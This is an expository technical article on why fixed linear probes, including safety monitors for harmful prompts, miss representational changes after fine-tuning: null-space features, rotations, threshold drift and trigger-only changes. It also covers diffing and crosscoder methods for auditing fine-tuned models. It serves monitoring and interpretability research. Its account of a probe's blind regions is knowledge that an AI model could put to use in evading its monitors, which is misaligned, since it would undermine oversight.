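# What kinds of representational change a fixed linear probe cannot detect

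## What a linear probe is and why it is kept fixed

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property can be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model carries at a given point, and auditors can use them to monitor a model with little compute. To compare two versions of a model, researchers fit a probe on the older version and apply it unchanged to the newer one. They take a steady score as a sign that the model still represents the property as before, although quite large changes inside the model can leave the score almost the same.

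### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. The vector's length depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, it is 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 activations, and a probe normally reads one of them, or an average over a few neighbouring positions.

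The choice of position matters because a probe on a text and a probe on the final position test different things, even at the same layer. In the models behind today's chat assistants, a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and the model produces its next word from the final position after the last layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) concludes that when a question follows a text in the prompt, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

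### From an activation to a score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name. Working with image classifiers, they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has adjustable parameters of its own but does not affect the model. When they fitted separate probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error in naming the pictured object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they list. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so they attribute the drop to deeper layers rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe therefore measures how well a weighted sum can separate the classes, which they call linear separability, and not how much information is there.

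For a yes-or-no property the procedure is short. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, provides a recent case, a probe for harmful requests. The labelled inputs are the 450 prompts of XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, a test set with alarming words in both classes (killing a computer process against killing a person). For each prompt Tsatsos records the activation after one chosen layer, averaged over the last eight tokens, and standardises it: from each coordinate he subtracts the mean over the training prompts, then divides by the standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its numbers are large. Logistic regression then finds one weight per coordinate and a single offset, which give

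score = w·h + b

where h is the standardised activation, w the weights and b the offset. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe, so a score of zero corresponds to one half. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that make the true labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. This is a convex problem, with no false optima to get stuck in, and two people with the same data and settings should end up with the same probe.

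The probe is then judged on examples that were not used to fit it. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt together with their contrasts, so that the probe could not benefit from having been trained on the same alarming words.

A probe's accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly at a given threshold, so it depends on how well the threshold is chosen. Tsatsos set the threshold so that the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores.

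The AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount. Accuracy at the old threshold might still fall sharply, which matters to anyone using the probe as a filter.

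Class separation, written d', is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes in units of their spread. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d' of 1 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d' of 2 to 0.92, and a d' of 3 to 0.98. Near the top of the AUC range, the same change in d' produces a smaller change in AUC, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.92 means the loss of a third of the separation. A small test set also limits the largest d' that can be measured. Laubrock computes d' from the AUC and notes that with 100 pairs of statements it cannot exceed 3.64, so two checkpoints that both reach this maximum may still differ in separation.

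### Fixed and refitted probes

Developers first pretrain a language model on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Post-training means the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. These include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues, and preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two candidate answers. Some developers add reinforcement learning. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights at any stage, and the base model is the checkpoint before the fine-tuning under study. A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage (OLMo 2 is an example), which lets outsiders follow the changes between stages.

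Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations afterwards. An investigator who has a probe trained on the base model can apply it to the later checkpoint with its weights, offset and standardisation constants unchanged, which makes it a fixed probe. Alternatively, they can train a refitted probe, using the same recipe and labelled prompts but the later checkpoint's activations.

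Tsatsos tested both a fixed probe and a refitted one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original probe had an AUC of 0.908. DeepSeek had fine-tuned this model on reasoning traces from its larger model R1, and on the resulting checkpoint the fixed probe reached 0.897 and the refitted one 0.930. The fixed probe sorts the new activations with the old boundary, while the refitted probe uses a boundary drawn for them, so the gap between the two scores measures separation in the new activations that the old probe does not capture.

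Some researchers keep only part of a probe fixed when they move it between checkpoints. Laubrock trains a probe on one checkpoint and tests it on another, but standardises each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own statistics, so the test depends only on the direction separating the classes. If fine-tuning only shifted the average activation, a strictly fixed probe could lose accuracy because its threshold had not moved, while Laubrock's would not. Some published comparisons make it hard to find out which method they used.

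### Reasons for keeping the old probe

A probe is kept fixed mainly so that checkpoints can be compared. If every checkpoint gets its own probe, a difference between two scores may come from the models or from the probes, whereas a single fixed probe measures every checkpoint in the same way. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fitted logistic regressions on 1,600 examples, following earlier work on true and false statements. It checked that the probes generalised within the original models (a held-out AUC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B) before scoring the same frozen probes on a series of fine-tuned models. It calls the resulting changes "probe drift".

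A probe may also be kept fixed because it is already in use as a monitor and nobody wants to retrain it. Tsatsos points out that a new probe for every release means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations and fitting again. Researchers may want to reuse a probe during training too. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested whether a probe from an early checkpoint could forecast how later ones would perform on benchmarks. One design, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another dropped from 0.67 to 0.56. Neither was a plain linear probe, so the figures do not carry over to linear probes, but they suggest that whether a probe keeps working depends on its design as well as on the model.

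A probe is also kept fixed because a refitted one may learn the task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. With 4,096 weights and 450 examples, a linear classifier can in general reproduce any labelling of its training set, including a random one. Testing on held-out examples reveals crude memorisation but not subtler kinds. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore introduced control tasks, which give each word type a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. The measure is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety,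 treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

A fixed probe is not trained on the later checkpoint, so a good score there cannot come from new training. This is only a partial safeguard, because the probe keeps whatever it learned on the base model. Tsatsos found that the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Keeping such a probe fixed also preserves its confusion of harmful prompts with ones that only sound harmful.

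### How the BERT studies compared models

Studying how fine-tuning changes a representation became popular with BERT, a 2018 Google model that practitioners fine-tuned for one task at a time. The best-known comparisons did not use fixed probes.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately for inference between sentences, question answering and grammatical parsing. They then froze each encoder and trained a new shallow network on its activations, so the probe was refitted for each model. Across eight linguistic tasks, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, while a BERT with random weights scored between 6 and 41 points below the original. They concluded that fine-tuning does not make the model forget linguistic structure, though the tuned model may not use the structure that is still available. They also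 noted that a supervised probe can learn to ignore everything except the property it is trained to predict, and they compared whole activation spaces to see what else had changed.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) used linear probes in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, but also refitted them. They trained 390 logistic regressions on 12 pretrained and fine-tuned encoders, and found that fine-tuning could raise or lower probing accuracy. In the upper layers of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews lowered accuracy by about 7 points on a test for swapped neighbouring words, while fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability raised it by about 5. Where accuracy fell, the team could not tell whether the knowledge was gone or just no longer linearly separable.

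One side experiment in that study comes close to using a fixed probe. Mosbach and colleagues took the part of the pretrained model that predicts missing words and attached it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned encoders. Its predictions got worse after both kinds of training, including the grammatical training that had improved the refitted probes for word order. Predicting missing words is a much broader task than detecting swapped words, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that a fixed component can get worse on the same fine-tuned model where a refitted probe improves.

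Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, trained two-layer neural networks from scratch on the original and the tuned activations, so their probes were refitted and also nonlinear. They also used a geometric method that groups examples into clusters that each have a single label. In the smallest BERT they studied, fine-tuning reduced the number of part-of-speech clusters from 3,936 to 20. In the standard-sized BERT, it moved the label clusters apart but largely preserved their relative positions.

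All of this is evidence about what a newly trained probe can recover. It gives some hope that an old probe will keep working, but none of these teams measured whether one does.

### Two questions and four kinds of change

Any probe's score indicates whether the information is still decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it from the activations. The score doesn't show whether the model still uses the information in the same way. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, attributes this gap to researchers training the probe and the model separately, so a probe can pick up a property that plays no part in the model's predictions.

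Fine-tuning can change a model in at least four ways that a fixed probe either misses or cannot identify:

- It can add new features in the null space of the probe, that is, in directions perpendicular to w, where movement does not alter the score.
- It can rotate a feature, so that the two classes now differ along another direction than the one the probe reads.
- It can recode a property nonlinearly, so that the activations still determine it but no weighted sum recovers it.
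- It can leave a feature as it was and change what the later layers do with it.

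## What the score of a fixed probe depends on

A fixed probe's weights w and offset b stay the same between checkpoints, so any of these four changes from fine-tuning can alter an input's score only by changing the dot product w·h.

### The part of a change that alters the score

Suppose a prompt produces the activation h in the base model and h + δ in the tuned model. The new score is

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

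so the score moves by w·δ. Any δ splits in exactly one way into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. If ŵ is the vector of length 1 that points along w, then

δ = (ŵ·δ)ŵ + δ⊥, where w·δ⊥ = 0

and the change in the score is ‖w‖(ŵ·δ), with ‖w‖ for the length of w. The perpendicular part δ⊥ has dropped out. It can be a thousand times as long as the part along w, and it can differ from prompt to prompt, without altering a single score.

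### What AUC and accuracy leave out

Published comparisons usually report a summary of the scores, such as the AUC or the accuracy, which discards more information. The following example, which later sections vary, shows how much. Let w have length 1 and let b be 0, so that a score is a position along w. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The class separation d' is then 2, the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, and a threshold at zero classifies Φ(1) = 0.841 of the examples correctly. An operator who wants few false alarms would choose a higher threshold, such as 1.33, which 1% of the negatives exceed.

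| Change to the activations | AUC | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Negatives above 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 0.841 | 1% |
| 5 units perpendicular to w | 0.921 | 0.841 | 1% |
| +2 along w for every input | 0.921 | 0.579 | 37% |
| All positions along w multiplied by 1.5 | 0.921 | 0.841 | 3% |

Adding 5 units perpendicular to w doesn't change the scores. Moving every input by +2 along w puts the class means at +3 and +1. Nearly all positives still score above zero, but so do 84% of the negatives, so accuracy falls to about 0.58, not much better than guessing. The AUC stays at 0.921 because the order of the scores is the same. Applying any other strictly increasing function to all the scores would also leave the AUC unchanged.

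Accuracy does not change when scores move without crossing the threshold. If fine-tuning shrank every score to a hundredth of its size, accuracy at a threshold of zero would remain 0.841, although the estimated probabilities would all be close to one half. Accuracy and AUC also stay the same when two inputs with the same label, such as two unsafe prompts, exchange scores.

Real updates often move scores in these ways. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts on public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the Mistral-7B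 base model and its instruction-tuned version. The AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911 in that comparison, and it changed by no more than this in any of the others. In the bell-curve picture, shifting the scores of both classes up by 1.3 standard deviations would produce such a rise in flagged benign prompts. Scores moved the other way between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, although its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

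Shire and Kim also tested whether a shift and a stretch of the benign scores could account for this movement. They adjusted the old scores of benign prompts to the mean and standard deviation of the new ones and calculated how many would exceed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of 63 comparisons, and in 46 when they adjusted only the mean. Among the 22 comparisons in which the false-positive rate had really changed, the counts were 17 and 9, so the fit is looser where it matters most. Still, a shift plus a stretch describes most of the change in the benign scores, and it does not change the AUC when it is the same for both classes.

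The probes that Tsatsos moved from base models to distilled ones show the same pattern. On OR-Bench, their AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, while the share of harmless but alarming prompts they flagged at a threshold of zero rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

### Whose mean and standard deviation

A fixed probe also keeps the base model's standardisation constants, a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each coordinate i. With x for the raw activation, the full score is

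score = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + b

In raw coordinates, then, the probe reads the direction with entries wᵢ/sᵢ, and "perpendicular" means perpendicular to that.

Recomputing m and s on the tuned model, as Laubrock did, removes any common shift before the probe is scored. In the example, this returns accuracy to 0.841 after the shift of +2, while a monitor that kept the original m and s would still be at 0.579. New means cannot affect the AUC because they add the same constant to every score, but new standard deviations can, because dividing the coordinates by different numbers changes the direction that the probe reads.

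The recomputed mean and standard deviation also depend on the prompts used to compute them. In the example, a balanced pool of inputs has a mean of 0 along w and a standard deviation of 1.41, which combines the spread within the classes and the distance between them. A pool of negatives has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probe is fitted with the balanced pool's statistics and these are later replaced with the negatives' statistics, the share of negatives above the old threshold rises from 1% to 17%, although the model has not changed. Shire and Kim measured this effect on real updates. When they recomputed the statistics on class-balanced prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When only 1% of the prompts were harmful, as might be the case in live traffic, it was about 5 to 24 times the target. In eight of nine cases, that was worse than leaving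 the probe unchanged.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a related problem with probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The training pool held equal numbers of "ready" and "not ready" cases. On test sets where only 13% to 29% of cases were ready, the probes classified nearly every case as ready at the original threshold, and their accuracy was 0.23 below the best that any threshold could achieve. Choosing a new threshold with just eight labelled videos closed 93% of this gap without changing the direction, layer or standardisation. Even the best threshold beat always predicting "not ready" by less than three percentage points, so accuracy on such unbalanced test sets is a poor measure of how well a probe separates the classes.

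### The size of the blind region

A single weight vector w picks out one direction, so in a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, the probe's null space has 4,095 dimensions. If a change is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared length divides equally, on average, among 4,096 perpendicular directions. Its component along w is then typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. In the example, a random change of length 5 typically moves a score by about 0.08, which is too little to notice.

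Very large random changes do affect the score. When each standardised coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation has a length of about 64, and a random change of the same length moves a score by about 1. If each input's activation gets its own random change of that size, the standard deviation of scores within each class grows from 1 to 1.41, d' falls from 2 to 1.41, and the AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.841.

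Adding probes shrinks the blind region slowly. A bank of 100 probes with independent weight vectors still cannot detect changes in 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the projection of a random change onto the other 100 has about 16% of the change's length. A probe with many classes also covers few directions. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that the predictions of a linear probe with K classes depend on at most K − 1 directions, because only differences between the K class scores affect them. An 11-class probe for position therefore uses at most ten directions, in models whose activations have at least 1,024 coordinates.

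Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the unread part a name. For a set V of linear probes, the probe-invisible subspace K(V) contains every vector u that all the probes map to zero:

K(V) = {u : ℓ(u) = 0 for every probe ℓ in V}

K(V) is the null space of the matrix W whose rows are the weight vectors of the probes in the bank. Every probe in the bank gives the same score to two activations that differ only by a vector in K(V). Lee and Kondor point out that near-duplicate probes barely widen the part of activation space that a bank measures, so the number of probes overstates its coverage.

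They also measured how much of a new concept an existing bank of probes covers. Their bank held eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, all trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained a separate probe for privacy violations, and only 0.014 of its direction lay in the span of the eight. When they transferred this probe to a smaller Qwen model using only the directions the bank covers, it reached an AUC of 0.68, against 0.95 with the full activations. The lower score is still above chance, and they attribute such results to correlations between concepts. A fixed probe may therefore respond weakly to a feature that is almost perpendicular to it.

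A network's own output layer can have a null space too. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) considers networks with fewer outputs than coordinates in their last hidden layer, and separates the part of the representation that reaches the output from the part that does not. It takes extra readings with random weight vectors that are drawn once and never trained, so the readings can change only if the representation does. It does not guarantee that the readings contain information useful for the task.

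### Why real changes need not be random

The 1/64 figure is a baseline, not an estimate of what fine-tuning does. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, so if the training data concern the property that the probe reads, the activations are more likely to move along w.

Shire and Kim compared such movements by fine-tuning Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They recorded how the mean activation of benign prompts moved in standardised coordinates. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the mean had moved 28.9 units. The cosine of the angle between this shift and the probe direction was −0.0013, closer to zero than for most random directions, whose cosines average about 0.012 in absolute value. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean had moved 51.2 units with a cosine of 0.041, larger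 than for about 99% of random directions.

Multiplying each shift's length by its cosine with the probe direction gives a movement along that direction of about 0.04 units for Alpaca and 2.1 for the safety data. The share of harmful prompts flagged at the old threshold rose by 4 percentage points for Alpaca and 27 for the safety data. The safety shift's cosine of 0.041 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so even safety training moved the mean almost entirely within the blind region. But the shift was so long that its small component along the probe direction still changed the probe's results.

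Training can also move activations in directions that a fixed probe cannot detect. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that safety fine-tuning moves the activations of unsafe prompts towards the null space of the activations that the same layers produced before fine-tuning. The effect grew with depth and with the strength of the safety training. This null space is defined by a set of activations rather than by a probe, but the two are related when the probe is fitted by logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. The fitted w is then a weighted sum of the standardised activations the probe was trained on, so it has no component along a direction that none of those activations occupied. The fixed probe therefore cannot detect anything that fine-tuning later adds along that direction.

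### Equal outputs with different activations

A fixed probe can also fail although the model still computes exactly the same function. Theorem 2.1 of Lee and Kondor describes how far the activations of two such models can differ. It concerns the last step of a language model, where a matrix Λ turns the final-layer activation γ(x) of an input x into a list of output scores Λγ(x), one for each possible next token. Let a second model have activations γ\*(x) of the same length d and an output matrix Λ\*. The theorem has three assumptions:

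- The two models give equal output scores, Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x), for every input x in a given set.
- The activations γ(x) for that set of inputs span all d dimensions.
- Both output matrices have rank d, so that every direction in activation space affects some output.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix A such that

γ\*(x) = A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ\* = ΛAᵀ

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and A⁻ᵀ the inverse of that transpose. For the proof, pick d linearly independent rows of Λ. The assumptions imply that the corresponding rows of Λ\* are independent as well. Stacked into square matrices Λ_d and V_d, they satisfy V_dγ\*(x) = Λ_dγ(x). V_d is invertible, so γ\*(x) = V_d⁻¹Λ_dγ(x), with the same matrix for every input.

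The converse matters more for a fixed probe. For any invertible A, replacing γ(x) with A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ with ΛAᵀ leaves every output unchanged, because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. If A is minus the identity matrix, all final-layer activations change sign. The probe in the running example would then give each input the opposite of its old score, and its AUC would fall from 0.921 to 0.079. Another choice of A would make the difference between the classes perpendicular to w, which would reduce the AUC to 0.5. In both cases, a refitted probe could reproduce the old scores exactly.

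Lee and Kondor extend the theorem to output layers with biases and to outputs that agree only approximately. With biases, the activations may also differ by a constant vector, which can ruin a probe's accuracy but cannot affect its AUC. With approximate agreement, the activations are still close to a linear transformation of each other, but the bound is weak for directions that have little effect on the output. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already proved the basic idea, that models in a certain family have the same representations up to a linear transformation if the data are varied enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates that result for models with equal likelihoods.

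This does not show how often fine-tuning produces such a transformation, and the theorem rules it out in one common case. Many LoRA runs leave the output matrix unchanged, so Λ\* = Λ, and because Λ has rank d, A must be the identity. Equal outputs then require equal final-layer activations. But researchers usually place probes in the middle of a model, where the theorem does not apply because the later layers are nonlinear. Lee and Kondor leave open which changes of coordinates are possible there.

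### Silent and ambiguous failures

A fixed probe misses an important change in the model when its score stays the same. This happens when the change lies in the probe's null space, or when both classes shift equally and only the AUC is checked. The score can also stay steady because opposite changes offset each other. In the Llama-3.1-8B pair that Tsatsos studied, the AUC of 0.908 on the base model corresponds to a d' of 1.88. After distillation, d' was 2.09 for a refitted probe and 1.79 for the old one, so the classes had moved further apart while the old probe captured less of the difference.

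When a fixed probe's score falls, the cause can be ambiguous. Suppose the AUC in the running example drops from 0.921 to 0.841, so that d' is 1.41. The feature may have weakened, with the class means moving closer together, to +0.71 and −0.71. The means may instead have stayed in place while unrelated variation along w widened the spread, or the difference between the classes may have kept its full size and rotated by 45 degrees. Extra variation would be visible as a wider spread of scores. But if the classes form round clouds, a weaker feature and a rotated one give identical score distributions, so no statistic computed from the fixed probe's scores can distinguish them.

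In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe to recover which of several items a prompt has paired with a given name. They tracked its accuracy as a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of the fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but they decline to divide the change into rotation and lost information. The information that refitting did not recover may be gone, or it may be present in a form that no linear probe can extract.

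### One layer, one position, one set of inputs

A probe result also holds only for the layer where the probe was applied. In Shire and Kim's comparisons that started from base models, AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the layer they had selected for the probe but fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers. Between two versions of the Mistral-7B base model, the false-positive rate stayed the same at the selected layer but nearly tripled at another.

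How much a fixed probe's score changes also depends on the property it detects. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied fixed probes for four properties to two models, before and after compression or fine-tuning. After the same updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in AUC, compared with 8% of the probes that separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest. Checking only the XSTest probes would have given little warning of the losses in the personal information probes.

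Duan saw far larger falls in AUC than Shire and Kim. Token position may partly explain this, since Duan probed only the last token of the prompt while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, but the models, updates and choice of layers also differed.

The score also depends on the test inputs. If fine-tuning changes the activations only for prompts of a kind missing from the test set, such as prompts in another language or prompts that contain a trigger phrase, the score stays the same even when the whole change lies along w.

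## How to look for new features in directions the probe ignores

In interpretability research, a feature is a property that a model represents along one direction in activation space, with a strength that varies from input to input. Fine-tuning can add a feature and leave the property that the probe reads exactly as it was. If the new feature has direction u and strength a(x) on input x, then

h_tuned(x) = h_base(x) + a(x)u

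If u lies in the probe's null space, the probe's scores stay the same however strong the feature is. In the running example, a probe for harmful requests would keep its AUC of 0.921 even if the tuned model had also learned to recognise false claims in a user's message.

Refitting the probe would probably not reveal the feature either. The labels would still mark only whether each prompt is harmful, so fitting would favour giving u weight only if u helps separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. To find the feature, an investigator has to start from the activations rather than from a labelled property.

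### A new feature or an old one with new triggers

Suppose that after fine-tuning, chat messages with false claims produce activations 5 units further along u. Fine-tuning may have created this feature, or the base model may already have had it for other text, such as newspaper corrections, and fine-tuning may only have made it active on chat messages too. Subtracting the old activations from the new ones on the chat messages gives the same result in both cases. The only way to tell them apart is to search for inputs on which the base model is already active along u, so a feature can only be called new relative to the inputs searched.

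An investigator can fit a probe for a feature on the base model only if the feature already exists there, because the base model provides no examples of a new feature.

A feature can also be active only on inputs that the test set lacks. In that case, more probes will not help, whatever direction u has, and the investigator needs other inputs.

### The comparison in order

1. Run both checkpoints on identical tokens. Subtracting position by position makes no sense if the two models receive different text. Tsatsos fed in the prompts as raw text, without a start token or a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), so that each base model and its successors received the same tokens.
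2. Subtract the base activation from the tuned one at each layer and position, δ = h_tuned − h_base, after standardising both with the base model's constants.
3. Measure the share of the difference that lies along w, which is Σ(ŵ·δᵢ)² / Σ‖δᵢ‖² over all inputs i. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction gets 0.024% on average. For the mean shift in Shire and Kim's safety fine-tuning, the cosine of 0.041 gives a share of 0.17%. That is seven times the random figure.
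4. Remove the part along w and look for the main directions of the rest. The average of δ captures any shift common to all inputs. After subtracting this average, principal component analysis finds the direction in which the remaining differences vary most, then the next such direction perpendicular to it, and so on.
5. Add each direction to the model's activations, or remove it, and check whether the output changes.

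Principal component analysis ranks directions by the variance along them, so it can rank a rare feature low. Suppose the feature adds 5 units on 1% of the inputs, while general drift gives each coordinate of δ a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature then contributes about 0.25 to a total variance of about 1,024. An investigator who can guess what triggers the feature does better by comparing prompts that trigger it with similar prompts that do not. With 100 prompts in each group, the difference between the two group averages of δ has a component of 5 along u and random noise of length 4.5. Its cosine with u is about 0.74, which is high enough to test the direction in step 5.

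### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in the average difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, about baking for example. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had learned to express a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

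The team treated each purpose as unknown. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged δ, the difference in middle-layer activations, separately at each of the first five token positions. To interpret the averages they used Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt built to make the model repeat a token and records which tokens the model predicts. For the model trained on number sequences, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. The team also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to its activations while it was writing, and the resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data.

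They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no activation results but could send 50 prompts. For detailed descriptions of the purpose, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

The method worked much less well when the training data was more varied. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat tuning left few or none. Chat tuning may still add features that barely change the average. A feature active on 1% of inputs contributes only 1% of its strength to the average, and a varied training set could produce many such features in different directions. An auditor can therefore conclude little from an unremarkable average when a model has been through broad post-training.

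### Choosing inputs, layers and positions

The search should start with the probe's own test prompts, because the published score comes from them. It should then move to general web text and chat conversations, and finally to any inputs that the fine-tuning is likely to have affected.

Using raw text without a chat template makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out the positions where chat tuning may matter most. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that 40% of the features specific to a chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Running both checkpoints again with the template included is therefore worthwhile. With Llama models, the team had to replace some template tokens with ordinary ones because the models' embeddings for them (the vectors that enter the first layer) were very unusual.

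Early token positions are especially worth checking. The next-token predictions of base and chat models differed more than three times as much over the first nine tokens of a response as over the whole response. In the narrowly fine-tuned models, later positions also generally carried less information about the purpose of the training, although the most informative position varied by model.

Both teams worked at the middle layer, where they expected the richest representations. An auditor would also examine the layer that the probe reads. Subtraction takes little enough compute to repeat at every layer, whereas the dictionary methods need separate training for each layer.

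### How a crosscoder compares two models

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from one model's activations and describes each activation as a sum of a few of those features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from two models, so an investigator can check which features the models share.

For each input, the crosscoder takes the base activation and the chat activation at the same layer and token. It computes a strength for every feature j:

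f_j = ReLU(e_j,base·h_base + e_j,chat·h_chat + b_j)

where the vectors e and the offset b_j are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero. Each feature has two output vectors, d_j,base and d_j,chat, and the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation by multiplying that model's output vectors by the shared strengths, adding them up and adding a constant. Training adjusts everything so that both reconstructions are close to the real activations.

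The lengths of the two output vectors then serve as a test of ownership:

r_j = ½(1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

An r_j of 0.5 means the two vectors have equal lengths, and an r_j of 1 means the base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call features with r_j of at least 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

### Shared features that look new

The L1 penalty, a common way to enforce sparsity, adds f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) to the training loss for every feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty makes a shared feature look chat-only.

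One way a crosscoder can make an existing feature look new is complete shrinkage. If a feature contributes only a little to the base activations, training may shrink its base vector to zero, because doing so lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. The base model still has the feature, but its contribution is now part of that error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only and a chat-only copy. A shared feature of strength α whose output vectors both have length 1 adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the L1 loss. Splitting it into two copies adds α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is also 2α, and the reconstructions are identical. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the correct description, the single shared feature.

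BatchTopK, another sparsity rule, limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs and keeps the strongest. Two copies of a feature count twice toward this limit, while a shared feature counts once. The rule does not directly penalize the length of a vector.

Minder and colleagues checked the features by finding the multiple β of f_j d_j,chat that best fits the base activations and the multiple that best fits the chat activations. The ratio of the first to the second, ν, is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the table below, a tuned-only feature is one whose base vector has nearly vanished (r_j of at least 0.9), and it counts as false if ν is above 0.6.

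| Tuned model | L1: tuned-only features | False | BatchTopK: tuned-only features | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
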